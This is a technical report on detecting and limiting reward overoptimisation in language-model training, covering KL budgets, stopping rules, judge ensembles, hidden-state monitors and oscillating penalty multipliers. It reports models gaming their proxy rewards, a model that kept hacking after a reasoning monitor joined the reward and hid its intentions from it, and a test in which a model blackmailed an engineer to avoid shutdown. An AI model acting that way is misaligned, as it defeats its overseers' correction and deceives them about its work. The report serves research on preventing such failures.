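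The size of the policy seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Because they compared only two sizes, this is weak evidence that a limit found on a small model will suit a large one.

A gold reward measures how far the proxy departs from its labels, but it misses any error in human labels themselves, such as when a labeller prefers an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues' experiment does not include this second error, so a pilot that uses a stronger reward model as its true objective may set the limit too high.

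### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data raised the gold reward, but they found no clean law for how a and b depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026). With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller.

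In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The policy sees the results of M comparisons and chooses a relevant answer, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that has no information about the rewards. Its average gain is then at most:

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

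The proof has two parts, one for the budget and one for the data. The first uses the fact that the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference policy. Let f be t times the amount by which the reward exceeds its mean. The reward is normal under the reference policy, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

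For the second part, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even a perfect choice among these gains at most their highest reward. If rewards are normally distributed, the expected value of that maximum is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They rank about √(2M) answers by using the M comparisons to compare every pair. The policy then draws a random group of about e^K relevant answers from the ranking and returns the best one, which uses at most K nats. If the budget is the limit, the gain approaches σ√(2K) for large K. If the data are the limit, the gain is below the ceiling by a factor of about √2, because the comparisons rank only about √(2M) answers instead of 2M.

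The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. With p set to 0.01 for illustration, the ceilings are:

| Comparisons M | Largest useful budget (nats) | Ceiling on the gain (in σ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.45 |

Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 14%. The formula cannot set a budget from scratch, because nobody knows p for a real data set. It is more useful for adjusting a budget found in a pilot. With ten times as much data, that budget can grow by at most about 2.3 nats (log 10).

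To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

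This is strong evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost linear in log M over this range of M. With error-free labels, √(log M) fitted the results for the two larger proxies better, by a statistically significant margin. With noisy labels, log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy slightly better.

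The experiment selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy, and its preferences came from a reward model instead of people. The theory also does not explain why the true reward falls after the peak, because its proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real proxies are worse estimates, so Gao and colleagues' curves are a better guide to what happens to them after the peak.

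### A nat means different things to different optimisers

A KL limit found with one optimiser may be wrong for another. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reach the point where it started to fall. With best-of-n, divergence from the starting model grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

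A policy's KL divergence can also come from changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to use either of two spellings for each of ten words, and training makes it always use the first. This adds 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, without making any answer better or worse. That is more than the whole budget in the best-of-n example. OpenAI sums this up as "not all nats are equal". In the settings it had studied, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

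When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between the two rewards and reached a higher peak gold reward.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible answers, and there are two alternative proxies:

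| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers. The average true reward is 0.31 before optimisation. Optimising proxy A with best-of-n raises the true reward to 0.68 and then lowers it to 0.10. Reweighting the answers to the exact optimum of KL-penalised training raises it to 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. With a third method, a simplified stand-in for prompt changes, the true reward ends at 0.60. This method can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount.

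These endpoints make best-of-n look much more dangerous than reweighting, but the methods also stop at very different distances. The KL divergences follow from Wahi's numbers:

| Method under proxy A | KL (nats) | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-8 | 1.11 | 0.68 |
| Reweighting, penalty weight 1/6 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| Restricted shift, at its limit | 1.22 | 0.60 |
| Reweighting, penalty weight 1/20 | 2.66 | 0.40 |
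| Best-of-48 | 2.67 | 0.41 |
| Best-of-4,096 | 5.30 | 0.10 |

At equal KL distances, best-of-n and reweighting are almost equally good. The restricted shift does worse at about the same distance because it moves probability less selectively. KL distance is therefore a fair basis for comparing two methods that both improve the proxy efficiently for a given distance, but not for comparing either of them with a less efficient one.

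The location of the proxy's error matters even more. Proxy B overrates the most common answer, and under it best-of-4 lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.05 while moving only 0.49 nats. Under proxy A, best-of-4 moves slightly further, 0.57 nats, and doubles the true reward to 0.62. A limit of half a nat would therefore block the gain under proxy A but allow the loss under proxy B.

Wahi also gives a guarantee that holds for any optimiser. If the proxy's error lies within a range of width w, a policy that moves K nats can change the average error by at most w√(K/2). With w = 1, a move of 0.02 nats can change it by at most 0.1. At 2 nats the bound equals the full width of the range, so it no longer rules anything out. Practical budgets of 6 to 10 nats are well beyond that point, so measurements are needed to show that they are safe.

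### Does a KL penalty do more than stop the run earlier?

A KL penalty lowers the reward by β times the policy's KL divergence from a reference policy, so training settles at some distance from the reference. If training reaches the exact optimum, the resulting policy also has the highest proxy reward of all policies within that distance, so the penalty is equivalent to a cap on KL. A penalty can improve on a cap only if it leads training along a better path.

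Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. Runs with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same KL divergence, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the policy changes in each update, so even the runs without a penalty were partly constrained.

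Newer experiments with other models gave different results. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models with and without a penalty. They also tested gradient regularisation, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient. This steers training towards policies whose reward hardly changes when the policy changes slightly, on the theory that narrow peaks in a proxy are often errors.

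| Task and proxy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat, 3B model, reward model (win rate) | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths, 0.5B model, rule-based check (accuracy) | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths, 1.5B model, language-model judge (accuracy) | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the chat experiment, every run was stopped early according to its win rate during training, so earlier stopping alone can't explain the KL penalty's advantage. However, the strength of each penalty was tuned, which gave the penalised runs more attempts than the run without a penalty.

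The two maths experiments show that a KL penalty is worthwhile when the reward is easy to exploit. The language-model judge was easy to fool, and without a penalty a smaller model learned to add excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags. The rule-based check, which compared the final answer with the correct one, was much harder to exploit, so the penalty mostly held back useful learning.

Ackermann and colleagues also found evidence that the path optimisation takes affects the result. They periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one, so that the penalty restarted from zero. In theory, the optimum after i resets is the same as with a single penalty of weight β/i. Yet for a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, resets gave a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence than any fixed weight they tried. The win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. One of the four models they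 tested did not benefit. Its win rate was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without them.

Other results favour stopping over a penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector flagged reward hacking gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model higher win rates than training with a KL penalty. According to the paper, the penalty restricted the policy too much. This approach requires a working detector, unlike a KL penalty.

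A penalty may also only postpone the failure. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training from the best model so far and used that model as the reference. Even with β raised to 0.1, training became unstable after a brief improvement. *ARMOR* points out that a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference policy already uses them. If a shortcut makes up 5% of the reference policy's answers, using it every time gives a divergence of only log 20, or about 3 nats. With β at the extreme value of 1, the penalty discouraged all changes, including useful ones.

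Huang, Zhan and Xie (*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, 2024) prove that KL divergence is too weak to prevent overoptimisation when a model learns from a fixed set of preferences. They replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of new to old probability instead of its logarithm. If the new model always gives an answer that the old model gave one time in a million, the KL divergence is about 14 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about a million. The replacement changes one line of DPO and comes with a guarantee against overoptimisation.

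*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls a KL penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy. The paper notes that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards have dropped the penalty. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the reward is heavy-tailed, the proxy can rise enormously with almost no increase in KL divergence.

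A penalty is therefore worth trying when the proxy is a learned reward model or a language-model judge, but may be harmful when a program checks the answers. The run needs a limit in either case. Gradient regularisation is also worth testing, given Ackermann and colleagues' results, though it does not protect against a proxy that is wrong over a broad region rather than at a narrow peak.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

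In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, even though these have no separate reward model whose errors the policy could discover by trial and error. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of the penalty weight β for each method, and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

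As the KL divergence grew, the win rate first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a single peak but do not settle which formula is right, and the choice of formula determines where an extrapolated peak will lie.

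The decline can begin very early. Runs with a loose KL constraint often performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

The earlier check on DPO involves plotting the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Here too, the win rate first improved and then got worse as this value fell, so some decline was compatible with better summaries. The training loss and how accurately the model ranked preference pairs had little relation to the win rate.

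A DPO pilot should therefore vary β and save several checkpoints within the first pass through the data, because the final model alone may not show where quality peaked. People or an independent model should then judge each checkpoint's answers.

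## Compare the loss with outside measurements during the run

A pilot run can estimate where the true objective will peak, but the full run may behave differently, so it needs its own measurements. An outside measurement is an estimate of the true objective that is not used in training. Plotting it alongside the proxy loss shows whether the estimate is still improving as the loss falls.

True labels, such as an expert's verdict on each answer, give the strongest evidence. Automatic evaluations on held-out cases come next, followed by the scores of a second proxy or a group of them. Signals from inside the model are weakest, because someone must first show that they are related to the target. The weaker measurements are usually easier to collect, so a team can log them at every step and collect true labels at intervals.

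Because true labels are scarce, it helps to label answers to the same prompts at each checkpoint. Suppose accuracy on 100 prompts falls from 50% to 40% between two checkpoints. With different prompts at each checkpoint, the standard error of the change is about 7 points, so the fall could easily be chance. With the same prompts, if 15 answers got worse and 5 got better, the standard error is 4.4 points and the fall is fairly convincing.

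### A run that stopped giving answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) logged the true reward throughout a run that optimised only a proxy. They used GRPO to train the open model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, and instructed it to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, each measured relative to the starting model's answers, and did not depend on correctness.

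Over 476 steps, the proxy reward climbed from about −0.5 to +1.7. These are the results on 320 test questions:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy among those answers | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers account for the whole fall, since 65.7% of 10.9% is 7.2%. It is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed. Only about 35 formatted answers remained, and accuracy among formatted answers fell from 54% to 20% (one out of five) on a separate set of 84 questions.

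The training logs suggest that the token limit cut off the answer line, which came last. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than fits. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 in the second half of the run. The model may also have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and Sahoo and Shenk note that a test with a higher limit could separate the two explanations.

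The decline was visible early. They evaluated three checkpoints on the set of 84 questions:

| Step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | −0.35 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.34 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.09 | 33.3% |

At step 45, less than a tenth of the way through the run, the logged KL divergence was about 0.007 nats. Training software often logs this as an average per token, in which case the total for a 200-token answer was about 1.5 nats. Either way, a typical limit of 6 to 10 nats would not have stopped the run.

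Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score for how lawyerly an answer looks, to warn of this failure. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, and then barely differed between answers. They built it from the same features as the proxy, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. A check on the form of citations did no better, since all 12 case names it extracted from the trained model's answers passed.

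The share of answers in the required format and the share that reach the length limit would have exposed the problem, and neither measurement needs labels. This was a single run with a deliberately crude proxy, so the size of the collapse is not typical, but both measurements are worth logging in any run that expects answers in a fixed format.

### Rolling correlation and regret gap

Sahoo and Shenk used two diagnostics to compare the proxy with the true reward. The first is a rolling Pearson correlation between the two rewards over the latest 128 answers (four training steps). It is near 1 when answers that score higher on the proxy also have higher true rewards. At the end of the run it was −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero because the standard error with 128 answers is about 0.09.

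The correlation stayed near zero for most of the run, which showed that the proxy was bad at picking out correct answers but did not show when accuracy fell.

A high rolling correlation can also be misleading, because it is calculated within each window and doesn't reflect shifts in the averages between windows. For example, three early answers might have true rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, while three later answers have true rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and proxy rewards of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. The correlation is 1 in both groups, although the average true reward has fallen by 0.3 and the average proxy reward has risen by 0.7.

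The second diagnostic, the regret gap, compares the averages:

regret gap = (rise in proxy reward) − α × (rise in true reward)

Both rises count from the start of the run. The constant α is the slope of a line fitted to the two rewards during a warm-up, here the first tenth of the run. It gives the number of proxy points that went with each point of true reward. If the proxy rose by 0.2 in the warm-up while the true reward rose steadily with it by 0.1, α is 2. Three possible later readings are:

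| Rise in proxy reward | Rise in true reward | Regret gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.2 |

In the second row, the gap is large even though the target has improved. A positive gap shows that the target has fallen behind the proxy, which may be the benign case described at the start of this report. The true reward therefore needs its own plot.

The bigger weakness is α, which is calibrated on the assumption that the proxy and the true reward move together during the warm-up. If the proxy rises by 0.2 in the warm-up while the true reward falls by 0.1, α is −2. If the proxy is later 1.0 above its starting value and the true reward is 0.5 below, the gap is 1.0 − (−2) × (−0.5) = 0, so the method doesn't detect the failure. In the legal run, the warm-up lasted until about step 48, and accuracy on the 84 questions had already dropped from 50% to 33%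 by then.

The final gap in that run was 1.097. The proxy had risen by about 2.2, so the α term must have offset roughly half of the rise, although the true reward had barely moved. An α fitted to small, noisy changes could easily have this effect.

The true reward barely moved because Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0. Before training, 50.0% of the test answers were correct and 40.0% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were correct and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the average true reward fell by less than 0.07. A model that never answers gets the same average as one that guesses, so plotting the shares of correct, wrong and missing answers separately is safer.

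### When an evaluation falls twice in a row

A simple rule is to stop a run when its automatic evaluation score falls twice in a row. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *EvalStop*, using a simulation of a shared computing cluster. They generated the curves from assumed formulas instead of training models. In 60% of the simulated runs that optimised a reward model, the evaluation score peaked 55–75% of the way through and then declined. In the other 40%, it kept improving until the end.

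| Stopping rule | Diverging runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At 65% of the planned length | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| After two consecutive evaluation declines | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The loss rule was unlikely to succeed, because the simulated loss levelled off at the same stage in both kinds of run. That assumption is reasonable, since a loss curve shows little about the target, but it means that the 38.3% reflects the simulation's formulas rather than real training.

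The evaluation rule's figures also depend on assumptions about the noise in each score. When the researchers raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.12, the rule caught 69.6% of the diverging runs instead of all of them and stopped 14.0% of the healthy ones instead of none. They also assumed that the noise was independent from one evaluation to the next.

The most important assumption is that healthy runs keep improving, but real runs often plateau. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, three readings are equally likely to come in any of their six possible orders. One of those orders is two consecutive falls, so the rule has a one in six chance of stopping a healthy run after three readings. The probability of at least one such sequence rises to 52% with six readings and 77% with ten.

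If the true score instead rises from each reading to the next by one standard deviation of the noise, the chance that three readings fall in order is below 2%. We can therefore infer little about a run that has levelled off from the low rate of false stops in the simulation.

Two declines are a good reason to look more closely, but the size of the fall matters more than the number of declines. The rule would have stopped the legal run at step 45. If performance had been flat, chance alone would have put those three readings in descending order one time in six. However, the total fall of 17 points is more than twice its standard error, even without allowing for the reuse of the same questions. If it is unclear whether a fall is real, the team can re-evaluate the best and latest checkpoints on several hundred new cases.

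The rule also needs frequent evaluations. In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computation. Evaluating after every 15% saved 10%, and evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because hardly any readings were left after the peak.

### What an average can hide

Most evaluations report an average, which can improve while one part of the task fails completely. If accuracy drops from 80% to zero on 5% of the cases and rises by 5 points on the rest, the average goes up by 0.75 points.

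Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, found an extreme case while training a simulated humanoid robot to lift one leg. The training program made the task harder whenever the robot's average error was below 0.25 radians. The error was the difference between the intended and the actual joint angle, averaged over all joints and the whole movement. Suppose one of J joints misses by an angle e for a fraction ρ of the movement, while every other error is at most ε. Then:

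average error ≤ ρe/J + ε

If one of ten joints misses its target by e radians for 30% of the movement, it adds only 0.03e to the average error. If the other joints were perfect, that joint would have to miss by 8.3 radians, more than a full turn, before the average reached 0.25. The robot's hip missed its target by 59 degrees, about 1 radian, and the robot never learned to stand on one leg, yet the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07.

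The program raised the difficulty seven times, as fast as its settings allowed, and never refused an increase. Bora points out that a test that everything passes gives no information, and suggests counting the refusals. The proposed replacement test uses the largest error among the joints that should move and directly checks that the lifted foot bears almost no weight.

Another version of the robot had no reward term for its waist, which stayed twisted at its 45-degree limit for the whole run. Nobody could have found this fault from the average reward or the fall rate, because both were better than in the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7 for reward, and 2.8% against 5.3% for falls).

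For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to plot the score for each task or type of user as well as the average. But the lowest of many scores is partly bad luck. If a model's true accuracy is 50% on each of 16 tasks, and each task has 20 questions, the lowest score will typically be about 30%. A low score on one task is a reason to retest that task with more questions.

### Biases that more data will not remove

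Bora also describes two measurement errors that more trials would not fix. The first came from exploration noise, the random variation that training adds to a robot's actions so that it tries new things. During training, the foot reached 61–69% of its target height, but without the noise, the robot did not lift its foot at all. Random ankle movements had tipped the foot onto its toe while it still carried the robot's weight, and the program counted this as lifting. An evaluation should therefore run the policy the way people will use it. For a language model, this means using the deployment sampling settings and length limit.

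The second error came from starting all the simulated robots at the same moment and pushing them after the same delay, so every push arrived at the same point in the stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of the robots, but one of 2.0 from the same side knocked over only 50%. Simulating more robots would have reduced the random noise but not this error. When Bora instead pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, the share of walking robots that fell rose with the strength of the push, from 3% at 0.5 metres per second to 47% at 2.0 (averaged over four directions).

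A third mistake was in the summary, which reported the strongest push that the robot survived in at least one direction. A reader could easily have thought this meant every direction. The result looked good even though 38% of the robots fell when pushed in another direction. All these figures come from one simulated robot and one training seed, but the errors came from how the tests worked, so they can occur elsewhere.

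### Test on a different kind of case

Holding cases back from training protects against memorisation. It gives less protection if the held-back cases closely resemble the training cases, because a model can learn to behave well only on that type of case.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found this at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples:

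| Training examples | Misbehaviour on the test |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better ethical reasoning in the responses | 3% |
| More of the latter (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last two training sets look equally good on the test. But training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on those audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

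Before this training, the dilemmas indicated fairly well how the model behaved more widely. Afterwards, they mainly measured how it behaved in dilemmas of that type, and new ones of the same type would have shown the same improvement. The advice examples were so unlike the test that improvement on the test was better evidence of a general change. The audits are automated and have gaps. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is less certain how far the pattern extends to newer models.

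A run therefore needs at least one evaluation that differs from the training cases in its setting, format or criterion for success. The legal run had no such evaluation. Its test questions were new, but they came with the same instructions and 256-token limit as the training cases, so the test could not show whether the model had stopped committing to an answer or had only run out of tokens.

### A second judge, or several

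When labels and good automatic tests are unavailable, a team can score the answers with reward models or language-model judges that training does not use. If the training proxy's score rises while an independent judge's score falls, something is probably wrong. If both rise, the proxy and the judge may share a mistake.

Some teams use disagreement within a group of judges as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what this can and cannot detect. Let each judge's error be c + u, where c is common to all judges and u is the judge's own, with all these parts independent. For J judges, the variance of the error in their average score, and the expected variance among their scores for one answer, are:

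error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) × Var(u)

The common error does not appear in the second formula at all. With four judges:

| Variance of common error | Variance of each judge's own error | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

The members of the second group disagree with each other nine times as much as those of the first, yet their average is far more accurate. Search or training can exploit any error that remains in the average, so the first group is the more dangerous proxy.

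An error that all the judges share cannot be recovered from their scores alone. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if long answers really were one point better. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside information, such as a true label.

In tests with real models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, J judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)r) independent judges, so 1.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The estimate may be too low, because they measured the errors against another model's scores, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

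On school-level maths problems, the average of five judges still picked a correct answer out of 32 candidates slightly more often than a single judge did, by 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the candidates solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain might differ for a stronger model.

The choice of outside judge also matters. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where one judge could easily show an improvement while the other showed a decline.

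In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared disagreement with actual damage in three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained each version against the average of three reward models and used accuracy on maths problems as the true reward. The versions ranked in the same order on disagreement and damage, but with only three runs this would happen by chance one time in six. The paper describes the correlation within each run only in words, from "moderate" to "highest".

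Their measure of damage also had a flaw that would be easy to repeat. They divided each reward by its value at the start of the run, then subtracted one result from the other, and in one run this gap reached about −3 million. The first accuracy reading was probably zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.00000012 to the starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so a later accuracy of 36% would become 3 million. Subtracting the starting value instead of dividing by it, as the regret gap does, avoids the problem.

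*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a stress test that uses a single judge. During training, researchers change the formatting of some of the policy's answers and damage the content of others, then compare how much the judge's scores change. In the legal run, they could have removed the Latin phrases from some answers and reversed the conclusions of others. The proxy score would have dropped for the first group and hardly changed for the second.

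### Signals from inside the model

Output length is the simplest signal that needs no labels, and it is useful because many reward models score longer answers higher. It helps only with faults that affect length, and answers may also get longer for good reasons. KL divergence detects a wider range of changes but, as the previous section showed, does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

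Researchers have therefore looked for signs in a model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading or writing text. The evidence so far is promising but hard to turn into an alarm with a known error rate:

- *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* measures how far an answer lies from the starting model's answers inside a specially trained reward model. Hacked answers lay much further away for all four language models tested. GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, and the pattern did not appear in standard reward models.
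- *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracks a quantity called energy loss in the policy's final layer. It rises during reinforcement learning in general and rises excessively in hacked answers, so the difficulty is deciding how much is too much.
- *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains simple classifiers on a model's hidden states. They separated hacking from ordinary behaviour, often early in an answer, and also worked on fine-tuned models that had not been part of their training.
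- Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found that the policy's deeper layers represent two answers less similarly when people prefer one and reject the other. This suggests that hidden states contain information about quality, but it is not a test of detection.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran six detectors on games, simulated robots and other small environments, and compared the results with experts' labels for 2,156 episodes. The detectors found 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. However, some of the detectors compare the proxy with the true reward, so these rates don't measure how well a label-free method works.

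The share of correct alarms also depends on how common hacking is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacked answers and wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. If half of all answers are hacked, 94% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% are hacked, only 14% are. Most alarms may therefore be false early in a run, when a warning is most useful, so people need to read a sample of the flagged answers.

An internal signal may also stop detecting the problem once it is part of the training objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a monitor that detected reward hacking in programming tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model continued to hack but learned to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. A team that adds a warning signal to the loss as a penalty therefore needs a different signal to monitor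 the run.

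## Read a penalty that oscillates

Many training programs add a penalty to the loss and adjust its weight during the run with a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while a constraint is violated and falls while there is slack. The violation and the multiplier often oscillate for much of the run. These oscillations usually come from the way the multiplier adjusts, and they can occur whether the true objective is improving or getting worse.

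### The smallest case

Suppose the task is to maximise x, and x may be at most 1. The program maximises x − λ(x − 1), where λ is the multiplier. Let u = x − 1 be the violation, which is negative when there is slack. If x follows the gradient and λ rises in proportion to the violation, their rates of change are:

x′ = 1 − λ

λ′ = r u

Here r is the multiplier's learning rate. Since u differs from x only by a constant, u′ is also 1 − λ. Its own rate of change is −λ′, which gives:

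u″ = −r u

The same equation describes a weight on a spring without friction. The violation follows a cosine wave with a period of 2π/√r, and the multiplier swings around 1, the value at which the penalty for raising x cancels the gain. The multiplier rises as long as there is any violation, so it peaks just as x comes back to the limit. The high multiplier keeps pushing x down, so x is well below the limit by the time the multiplier has fallen back to 1, and the cycle repeats.

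This swing never dies out. The violation averages zero over a full cycle, but if the run stops at a random moment, x has a one in two chance of breaking the constraint and a one in three chance of breaking it by more than half the maximum amount. The total loss does not show the swing, because its average equals the loss at the correct answer however large the swing is.

When the multiplier starts at zero, as it commonly does, x reaches the limit at full speed and the largest violation is 1/√r. Increasing r from 0.01 to 1 reduces the largest violation from 10 to 1 and the period from 63 to 6.3. A faster multiplier (larger r) therefore makes the swings smaller and quicker but does not remove them.

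The example has no damping because the reward and the constraint are both linear. If the reward has diminishing returns, so that its slope falls by c for each unit of x, the equation becomes u″ = −c u′ − r u, and the oscillation shrinks. Many real runs settle for this reason. If the slope rises with x instead, the oscillation grows.

### Finite steps and friction

A computer takes finite steps. Suppose each step adds h(1 − λ) to x and h r u to λ, both computed from the old values. The squared size of the swing is (λ − 1)² + r u², and each step multiplies it by exactly 1 + h² r, so the swing grows at any step size. With r = 1, the swing grows by 37% per cycle if h is 0.1 and by 3% if h is 0.01. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows the same growth for problems with many variables.

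Updating x first, and then using the new x to update λ, removes the growth but not the swing. To make the swing shrink, the program can add a term proportional to the current violation, so that the price is λ + p u. The equation then becomes:

u″ = −p u′ − r u

The new term damps the oscillation. With finite simultaneous steps, this damping outweighs the growth if p is larger than h r. The table shows the largest violation in successive cycles for r = 1 and h = 0.1, starting from a violation of 0.5 and a multiplier of 1.

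| Update rule | First peak | Second peak | Third peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both at once | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| x first, then λ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both at once, with p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The growth in the first row soon stops because a multiplier cannot fall below zero. The multiplier reaches zero in the next cycle, and the peaks then stay at about 1.1. A swing of constant size may therefore be an unstable one that stopped growing because the multiplier reached zero.

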